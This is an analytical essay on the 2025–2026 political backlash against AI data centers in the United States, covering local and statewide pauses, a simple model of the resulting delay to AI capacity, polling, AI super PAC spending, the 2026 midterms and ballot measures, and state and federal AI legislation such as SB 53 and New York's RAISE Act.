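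Opponents don't always win. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began weeks later, Fortune reported. Opponents had partial success in Box Elder County, Utah, where the businessman Kevin O'Leary was planning a data center with up to 9 gigawatts of its own generating capacity on a project area of 40,000 acres. KSL's *Box Elder County poll* found that 71% of 513 registered voters opposed it. O'Leary agreed to reduce the area after pressure from the president of the state senate rather than a county vote. Even after being reduced and delayed, a project like this can still be one of the largest in the country.

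Local fights over data centers are now common enough to affect how developers choose sites. NationofChange reported that by August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction.

### Statewide pauses

By the autumn of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas had both imposed statewide pauses on data center development without waiting for a new law.

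New York's pause, which can last until July 2027, is milder than the bill the state legislature passed in June. That bill would have applied to data centers drawing more than 20 megawatts instead of 50, according to the North Dakota Legislature (2026). The state has not attracted the biggest data centers so far, but the order may hold back more development than that history suggests. Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* that large projects in New York, including data centers, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections.

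The Texas pause matters more to the industry because Texas has the most proposed data center construction by value. In early August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators and the main grid operator to stop approving connections for data centers until an audit was complete (Webb, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, 2026). About 300 large data centers could face delays, but the order did not cover many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler (*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026) described this as the latest of several efforts to slow development before the November election.

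Action by a Republican governor in Texas, the state with the most to lose, is stronger evidence of political pressure than action by a Democratic governor in New York. But Abbott tied the first pause to an audit, which can finish soon after an election. The length of the pause will be better evidence of his intentions than the announcement was.

Other states have stopped short of a pause. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings. In September, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed rules for data centers that did not include a pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). Legislators in 15 states have introduced moratorium bills. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) lists states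 likely to pause next, including Ohio, which ranks third in the value of proposed construction. Most state legislatures do not reconvene until early 2027, so they have not yet been able to respond to the summer's events.

### How much this could slow AI

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the country starts the year with 100 units of data center capacity and would normally double it to 200. If opposition delays 20% of the new capacity by a year, the country ends the year with 180 units, 10% less than it would have had.

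To turn that into a delay, we can ask when capacity would have reached 180 without any opposition. If it doubles smoothly over a year, capacity after t years is 100 × 2^t. Setting this equal to 180 gives

t = log₂(1.8) ≈ 0.85 years

The country is therefore about 0.15 years behind, or just under two months.

The delay does not grow if the same thing happens every year. In the second year, the country would normally add 200 units. Forty of these are delayed, but the 20 delayed from the first year are completed, so capacity ends the year at 180 + 160 + 20 = 360 instead of 400. That is still 10% below normal, or just under two months behind. If developers cancel the projects instead of delaying them, the shortfall is 15% after two years and approaches 20% over many years, a lag of nearly four months.

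Relocation would make the effect smaller. If half of the affected projects found another site quickly enough to open on time, only 10% of the new capacity would be late. A ban that spread from state to state would have the opposite effect, because developers would run out of places to go:

| Share of new capacity that arrives a year late | Capacity at year's end | Shortfall | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
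| 10% | 190 | 5% | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 180 | 10% | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 150 | 25% | 5 months |
| 100% | 100 | 50% | 12 months |

The lag depends much more on the share of projects delayed than on the growth rate. Even if growth were 30% a year instead of 100%, delays to 20% of projects would put the country only about 2.2 months behind.

20% is probably too high at present for opposition alone. Latitude Media (2026) reported figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that, of 110 projects worldwide due to open in 2025, 26% were late from all causes. Sightline warned that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late, but Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints and grid equipment shortages among the causes, along with opposition.

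These shortages also reduce the harm opposition does. If the country has enough transformers for only eight of ten planned data centers, residents who block one of the ten may just free up a transformer for another. Opposition would then change where data centers open but have little effect on how many do. It would reduce the total only once approved sites became scarcer than equipment.

The effect on capacity will also come late. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, and most projects that opponents stop have not started construction. A campus that a county rejected in the autumn of 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028. The construction boom of 2026 is weak evidence that opposition does no harm, because companies are still completing projects approved before the backlash grew. Similarly, the nuclear industry kept opening reactors for many years after utilities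 stopped ordering them.

Local opposition could also seriously harm one company even if the national lag is only two months. If opponents block the campus where a developer planned to train its next model, the developer may fall behind rivals whose sites are in less hostile counties. Executives therefore have reason to worry about local politics.

All of this assumes that displaced projects stay in the United States. Some could move abroad, which would reduce America's share of the world's capacity but not the total. That depends on other countries being willing to host them, and Milltown Partners reports that opposition groups are multiplying in Europe too.

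### Whether people are really objecting to AI

Many observers treat data centers as a proxy for AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls them the "most visible manifestation of AI" and the symbol of people's frustration with it. It also quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers."

People who oppose a data center usually give reasons other than AI. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% each naming water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI.

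Most of Gallup's respondents presumably meant the practical reasons they gave, since they were talking to a pollster and had no need to make a legal case. People at a zoning hearing might give practical reasons because those are the ones that count there. A county board can reject a project over its water supply, but probably not because the applicant's AI might put people out of work.

Other polling patterns also fit poorly with the idea that opposition to data centers is a proxy for hostility to AI. Young adults are more negative about AI than older people, but Gallup found no meaningful difference in total opposition to data centers by age. Pew's measure of concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while opposition to data centers in Heatmap Pro's poll rose sharply within a single year. Steady concern about AI cannot easily explain that rise, although people who already disliked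 AI may have discovered only recently that they could do something about it.

The evidence for the proxy view is weaker but not negligible. Two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers anywhere in the country, including those too far away to affect their water or view, though they could still worry about the national environment or the price of electricity. The gap between data centers and nuclear plants suggests that people object to more than large industrial projects in general. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), which an advocacy group published, found that 80% of registered voters thought large technology companies had too much power over local communities in negotiations about data centers. This complaint about who makes the decisions applies equally well to AI.

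Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When ARI offered clear rules, community input and protection against higher bills as an alternative to a moratorium on construction, 57% preferred the rules. The *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) from Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, described voters' views as "deeply fluid" and found voters receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power. Both groups were promoting the policy that did well in their surveys. Even so, if people were mainly trying to stop AI, the source of a data center's electricity should matter little to them.

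Most local opposition probably comes from concerns about bills, water and land, with distrust of AI and its owners making people less willing to put up with these problems. Residents often accept a factory that brings noise and traffic because they value the jobs or the product. More than half of the people who favored a local data center told Gallup they expected jobs, but few supporters mentioned any benefit from AI itself. The industry is asking communities to accept the drawbacks of data centers for a product that most Americans think is bad for society.

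The difference matters to a developer mainly because it determines what might persuade a county to approve a project. A company can pay for its own power plant or promise to cover the increase in household bills, and several have made such pledges. If practical complaints account for most of the opposition, these offers should lead to more approvals in 2027. Project Jarvis failed even though its developers had offered to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road, which is an early sign that such offers may not always be enough.

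## Elections in 2025 and 2026

A county board votes on one data center at a time, but a governor can affect every project in a state. Public anger is therefore a greater risk to developers if it influences elections as well as zoning hearings. Some observers thought this was happening in November 2025.

Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" toward the electricity grid. Mikie Sherrill won in New Jersey on a platform that included making data centers help pay for grid improvements. In Georgia, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard unseated two Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates. Hubbard had complained that large technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals" while residents paid much more for power. In *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, Goldman (2025)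 thought the issue had resonated but noted that no exit poll had tested this.

The exit polls supported other explanations. CBS News (2025) found that President Trump was a factor for many voters in Virginia and New Jersey, and that more of them voted to oppose him than to support him. Both states already leaned Democratic. Spanberger and Sherrill had also campaigned on the cost of living, which *How the economy flipped from a red to blue issue* (Zahn, 2025) identified as the common theme of that day's big winners.

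Georgia is the best evidence of the three, because a utility commissioner decides little besides rates. But Georgians who were angry about their bills could have blamed something other than data centers, since they were also paying for two new nuclear reactors that had gone billions of dollars over budget.

### What the AI super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs focused on AI policy spent money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Public First favors stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic. Each network has one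 arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

AI donors therefore did not all support the same side. A win for a candidate Public First supported could be good for Anthropic and bad for Brockman.

Three candidates backed by Leading the Future won Republican nominations in Republican-leaning seats in the March 2026 primaries. The group spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober in Texas, and $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said the wins all but guaranteed "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers." Public First's results were more mixed. It spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina who finished barely 1,000 votes ahead, and three of its Texas candidates went to runoffs.

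The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety legislation. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Super PACs that favor AI safety spent $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

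Both networks got little for their money. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data center construction, and told the two companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The candidate Leading the Future opposed had lost, but the winner also supported AI regulation. It is also unclear whether Leading the Future's money decided the race. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million of help from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

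Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He said that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attacks brought Bores close to winning. The attacks surely made Bores better known, but so did $19 million of support, which Calvin left out of his explanation.

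Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that the super PACs were mainly trying to influence other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who promotes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First wanted to show that they will have support. If so, the number of politicians who stay quiet about AI regulation is a better measure of the PACs' effect than the number who lose.

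The early evidence was not encouraging for Leading the Future. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had angered the White House with an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and still won a race for the state senate. But on the same day, another Utah Republican, Representative Blake Moore, beat a challenger who had made Kevin O'Leary's huge data center project a central issue, even though Moore had declined to oppose it. A candidate could evidently take the less popular side of a data center dispute and still win, at least in a Republican primary.

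The AI super PACs spent much less on the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The table shows how some of the candidates did in November:

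| Race | Candidate | Main AI supporter | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a pro-data center super PAC | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | About $270,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | About $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
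| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | About $860,000 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | About $590,000 | Lost, about 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $500,000 in the primary | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |

Buckhout was one of the three supposedly guaranteed lawmakers.

AI super PACs spent $79 million in total across 68 House and Senate seats. The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. In March, it had planned to spend $125 million by itself.

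The industry might reasonably say that other groups together outspent it. PaidForPolitics' *Outside money, race by race* (2026) puts all outside spending on House and Senate races at $4.0 billion, so AI super PACs accounted for about 2%. They had a major influence in a few primaries but little in November.

Win rates are a bad measure of what super PAC spending achieved, because a super PAC can reach almost any win rate by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

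Losses in competitive races are also hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, but so did many whom neither supported. A super PAC that had spent the same money on Republicans for a cause unrelated to AI would have had similar results.

Opponents could use the money as a line of attack, which does seem new. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline," and Democrats ran an ad attacking Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC. This fits Culpepper's warning that spending meant to keep an issue quiet can draw attention to it. Direct contributions may work better because fewer people notice them. Citation Needed (2026) records that donors with ties to the AI industry gave about $109,000 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and about $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both held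 safe seats, so the donors had allies in the leadership whichever party won.

### November 3, 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, securing 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats within three days. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026) called it the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans.

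Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The figure comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising.

*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) also uses AdImpact data, but its much lower figure of $173 million covers only the general election and was published a few days before the vote. Democrats had spent $140 million of that, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, cites estimates of about $60 million, but for ads about AI and "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor.

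These totals don't measure how much campaigns spent opposing data centers, because an ad with 25 seconds on grocery prices and five on data centers can count in full. Still, political advertising has changed considerably. Tech Oversight found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats and their allies mentioned big technology companies. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for a 2026 ad that made an openly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't find one.

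More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. Even a single state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs drew over $4 million in data center ads from candidates and their allies, with both parties spending about the same.

Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so the number of campaigns that chose this one shows that it worked. But campaigns also copy each other, and a message can test well without changing anyone's vote. *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (Britschgi, 2026) reports that operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were doing poorly, and that some candidates had started to talk about other things.

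Data Center Watch looked at 34 races for governor with a declared winner and found that 32 of the winners supported stronger data center regulation or restrictions. Twelve of them supported bans or moratoria.

Candidates' promises were particularly detailed in Texas. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that new senator James Talarico wants to end a state sales tax exemption for data centers projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called for a moratorium on construction until the legislature could meet. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that promising to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. Tucker may be right, but Democrats who talked less about ranchers' water also won statewide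 that day.

### The ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided directly on data centers. By the usual count, they approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local measures. Britschgi counts two losses for data center opponents instead of one. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) count 47 measures, of which 44 passed, in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, an article from the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Deciding which measures to include takes some judgment. For example, the usual list includes one in Emporia, Kansas, that prohibited certain battery storage systems.

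Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoria or tighter zoning, and 21 of the 47 were in Ohio. Slade and colleagues found that 77% of the 265,967 votes favored restrictions. The average was about 5,700 votes per measure, so these were mostly small places, and in each one somebody had already cared enough to get a measure onto the ballot. A large city with no data center planned might vote differently.

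Even so, 77% is close to the level of opposition that Gallup and Heatmap Pro found nationally. People seem to answer a ballot question much as they answer a similar question in a poll.

### Did data centers decide who won?

The Associated Press concluded that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters called them the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Mills reported that data centers made up 1% of what drove votes.

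Exit polls seem to contradict this. More than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mathis (2026) gives a figure of 56% in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*

As with Gallup's and Navigator's questions about priorities, the wording explains part of the gap. Voters can also call an issue a major factor when it didn't change their vote. For example, a lifelong Democrat who hates a nearby data center can truthfully say that it mattered a great deal, even if they would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

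CBS News has better evidence that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too, and they mostly voted for Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, reports similar opposition in August, from 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Despite its headline, the article claims only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the result.

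In South Carolina, Andrews made data centers a large part of her campaign and beat Graham by 4.4 percentage points. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so vote switching over data centers decided the race only if more than 2.2% of all voters switched to Andrews for that reason. If the state resembled the country in NBC's poll, that is almost three-quarters of the 3% who put data centers first, and some of them must have been Democrats already.

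That calculation could be too strict, because some people who told NBC that their main concern was the cost of living may have blamed data centers for their electricity bills. Britschgi argues this, and many Democratic ads encouraged the connection. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) quotes Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, as saying that the election was "about costs and corruption," and that data centers involved both, because builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power.

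If that is how it worked, data centers gave voters someone to blame for high prices. But Democrats had other things in their favor. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo 2026) lists the cost of groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the president's party's usual losses in midterm elections. Garofalo, who works for a group that campaigns against corporate power, thinks these causes predicted a Democratic win but not one this large. Data centers may have supplied some of the difference, but so may anything else that made Trump unpopular.

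Newsweek tried to isolate the issue by scoring every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans it had recorded as losing, 13 were boosters. Judging whether that hurt them requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If the share among Republicans in similarly competitive districts was also 13 in 15, then being a booster made no difference. Party could also explain the result, since Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. Many House races were also still undecided at the time of the count.

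However, Britschgi cites an analysis of ads and election results which found that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This doesn't show that the ads backfired, because campaigns buy the most ads in close races, where even a winner does worse than a Democrat in a safe seat. Britschgi's own explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so opposing them no longer set Democrats apart.

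The New Republic cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign that data centers mattered. One district can't settle whether they did, because Democrats also had surprise wins that year in places with different local disputes.

A better test would compare places that voted alike in earlier elections but differed in whether anyone had proposed a data center. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Republican share of the vote fell by eight points in places with a proposal and by seven in places without one. The one-point difference would be an estimate of the proposal's effect, and the other seven points would be the national swing.

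Even this comparison could miss a lot. Developers choose sites for their cheap land and power, so the two groups of places would differ in other ways. Television ads and higher electricity bills also reach people who live far from any project. Pew found that living near a data center makes little difference to people's views, so the local effect might be close to zero even if the national effect was large.

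After the election, a poll by Hart Research for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In September, neither party had a clear advantage on AI in general. Democrats may have gained an advantage by campaigning on data centers, but Climate Power wanted that result, and people who have just voted for a party tend to trust it on most issues.

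On this evidence, data centers could plausibly have swung a few very close races, but they probably did not decide control of Congress. The Democrats' margin in the House was far too large to be explained by an issue that 3% of voters ranked first.

### What candidates promised

An issue can change policy without deciding elections if candidates think it might. The evidence for this is much stronger, because candidates' positions are public and several of them changed during the campaign:

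| Candidate | Earlier position | Later position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Crowley (D), Wisconsin governor | Opposed any moratorium on data centers | Supported one, and an end to their sales tax exemption | Won |
| Josh Shapiro (D), Pennsylvania governor | Declared the state "all in on AI" | Imposed new restrictions on data centers | Won |
| Greg Abbott (R), Texas governor | Called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" | Paused approvals and sought to remove tax incentives | Lost |
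| Jon Husted (R), Ohio senator | Courted data centers as lieutenant governor | Sponsored a bill to protect households from grid costs | Lost |

All four were under attack from the other party. Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers." PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that Hinojosa called Texas under Abbott the "wild west of data centers" and later dismissed his change of course as an election-time ploy. In Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the attacks came from Republicans. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* reports that Shapiro's challenger accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, and that Tom Tiffany, a close ally of Trump, ran ads against "data center David Crowley."

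Crowley's case is the most informative because the Associated Press attributes his move against data centers to pressure from Tiffany, a Republican. Without that report, Crowley might seem to be just following his fellow Democrats, since one of his primary rivals had taken a harder line. Tiffany attacked him from a position one would expect a Democrat to take, which makes sense only if Tiffany's campaign thought Republicans and undecided voters would like it.

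Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's House seat after running ads that promised to "stop data centers." Trump kept defending data centers and wrote in August that communities should refuse them only if they want to be "backwards and poor," but few candidates in difficult races repeated this argument.

The two Democrats in the table won and the two Republicans lost, so changing position doesn't seem to have turned a loss into a win for anyone, though it may have narrowed Abbott's and Husted's losses. Whatever voters thought of Abbott's motives, his pause was already in force by election day.

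This also helps explain why the issue's effect is hard to detect in election results. If both candidates promise restrictions, a voter who wants restrictions has no reason to prefer either one on that issue. A statistical study would then find that data centers had no effect on votes in the races where public opinion most influenced what the winner would do. Such a finding would not show that developers can ignore the public.

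Politicians' beliefs about what caused the election result may therefore matter more than the real causes. Leicht had expected them to look at the results to see where people cared. The 40 ballot measures are easy to understand and all point the same way, and a debate about exit poll wording is unlikely to reassure a nervous governor. On November 11, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers. Other politicians may decide that the issue was a fad, particularly if electricity prices fall before 2028.

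The pressure could work differently abroad. American candidates for governor need close to half the vote, so both parties have a reason to adopt any popular position that carries little political risk. In a country with proportional representation, a small party could campaign on AI and win seats even if the larger parties didn't change their positions. But 3% of the vote would not be enough in Germany, where a party normally needs 5% to win seats.

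The promises were also mostly about data centers. Lasher campaigned on the safety of AI models, and Tech Oversight found some ads about children or about companies using AI to deny health coverage, but the most common theme linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption. These winners could make a developer's next data center much more expensive without imposing any new rules on the model trained there.

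The 32 governors who favor "stronger regulation or restrictions" don't agree on much. The phrase could cover anything from a reporting requirement to a limit on water use, and 20 of the 32 had not supported a ban or a moratorium. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, said developers should expect the winners "to want to deliver on those promises." He added that host communities could lose tax revenue as a result. Governors will hear that argument more often now that they have budgets to balance.

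Two days after winning, Crowley told the Associated Press he was considering measures that included making developers disclose more about their water and energy use and protecting households and taxpayers from the cost of powering data centers. He was also considering requiring a community's support before a project can go ahead, the only one of these measures that would let residents stop a project.

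## Laws passed, blocked and weakened, and how well they were aimed

Most of the politicians who won in November 2026 take office in January, so few of their promises about data centers have reached a legislature yet. But Congress and the states had already been fighting over AI law for a year and a half, while most Americans told pollsters they wanted stricter rules.

### Who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws

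In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. House and Senate leaders and the White House all backed the ban at first, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). In the Senate, supporters revised it to deny certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

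Voters disliked the moratorium. In a May survey of 1,022 voters described by Mahoning Matters, 59% opposed it and 25% supported it, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. A June YouGov survey of 763 voters found about three opponents for every supporter (Toscano and Bailey, 2025, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, commissioned the first survey, and the Institute for Family Studies published the second. Both groups opposed the moratorium, so the wording of the questions may have favored their side, but the margins are large.

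However, the first survey ran from May 20 to 22, and the House passed the bill on May 22. The moratorium was therefore already unpopular when the House passed it, so something other than public opinion must have changed by July.

The main change was who opposed the moratorium. By the time of the Senate vote, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had publicly opposed it, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Parents whose children had died after online harms wrote to Congress. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged listeners of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators and texted President Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

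The contest was closer than the lopsided vote suggests. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats and their allies 47. A tie would have left the moratorium in the bill, so its opponents needed four Republicans. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a reporter who counted three Republicans likely to join them the night before the vote. One more would have been enough to defeat Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort to keep the moratorium.

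Cruz had tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, by cutting the moratorium to five years and exempting laws that protect children and country musicians. Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). After that, senators had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for the losing side, and even Cruz voted for removal. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the provision, but far fewer would probably have done so if their votes had decided the matter.

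State officials and organized conservatives seem to have been mainly responsible for the Senate removing the moratorium on state AI regulations, and public opinion seems to have made it safe for Republican senators to side with them. The officials were also defending their own power, and some would probably have objected whatever voters thought of AI. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Mowshowitz thought fear of an AI catastrophe had essentially nothing to do with the result.

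### Preemption without Congress

Technology companies tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through a defense bill that Congress had to pass. An Institute for Family Studies survey found 57% of voters opposed to the idea and 19% in favor. On December 2, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the bill "wasn't the best place" for such a provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

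Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order that sought a similar result using existing presidential powers. Besides the threat to withhold funds, the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed two federal commissions to consider whether their own rules could override state laws, and called for a draft law that Congress could pass.

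The draft law was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own purchases of AI. Voters and state officials had already shown they would fight over the first two, so the order looks like an attempt to avoid opposition from the coalition that had just won. But the exemptions cover only the proposed legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

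The attempts since 2025 have become narrower:

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | Defense bill | Would have blocked state regulation | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits and loss of funds | In force, but cannot itself cancel a law |
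| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three years of preemption | FRONTIER Act replaced it |
| July 2026 | First FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties for developers in three areas | Sponsor is rewriting it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats some laws as already preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
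| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Overrides only laws weaker than the federal one | Not enacted |

Congress has not yet passed any of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the question goes to a Democratic House in January.

Federal pressure may still have weakened one important law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 tried to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make decisions about people, and Trump's order singled it out for criticism. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notifying people. EPIC, a privacy group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." But Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after complaints from businesses, so its legislators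 might have rewritten it without the lawsuits.

### What California and New York enacted

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, in September 2025. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones, and the law covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train one. All of them must:

- publish a report when they release a new model
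- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

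SB 53 is a much milder version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the move from liability to transparency in later state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Before passing SB 53, legislators softened it further by dropping a requirement for outside audits.

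In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025. Their version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments dropped the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

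New York remained stricter in one respect, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The state is also creating an office to oversee developers. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

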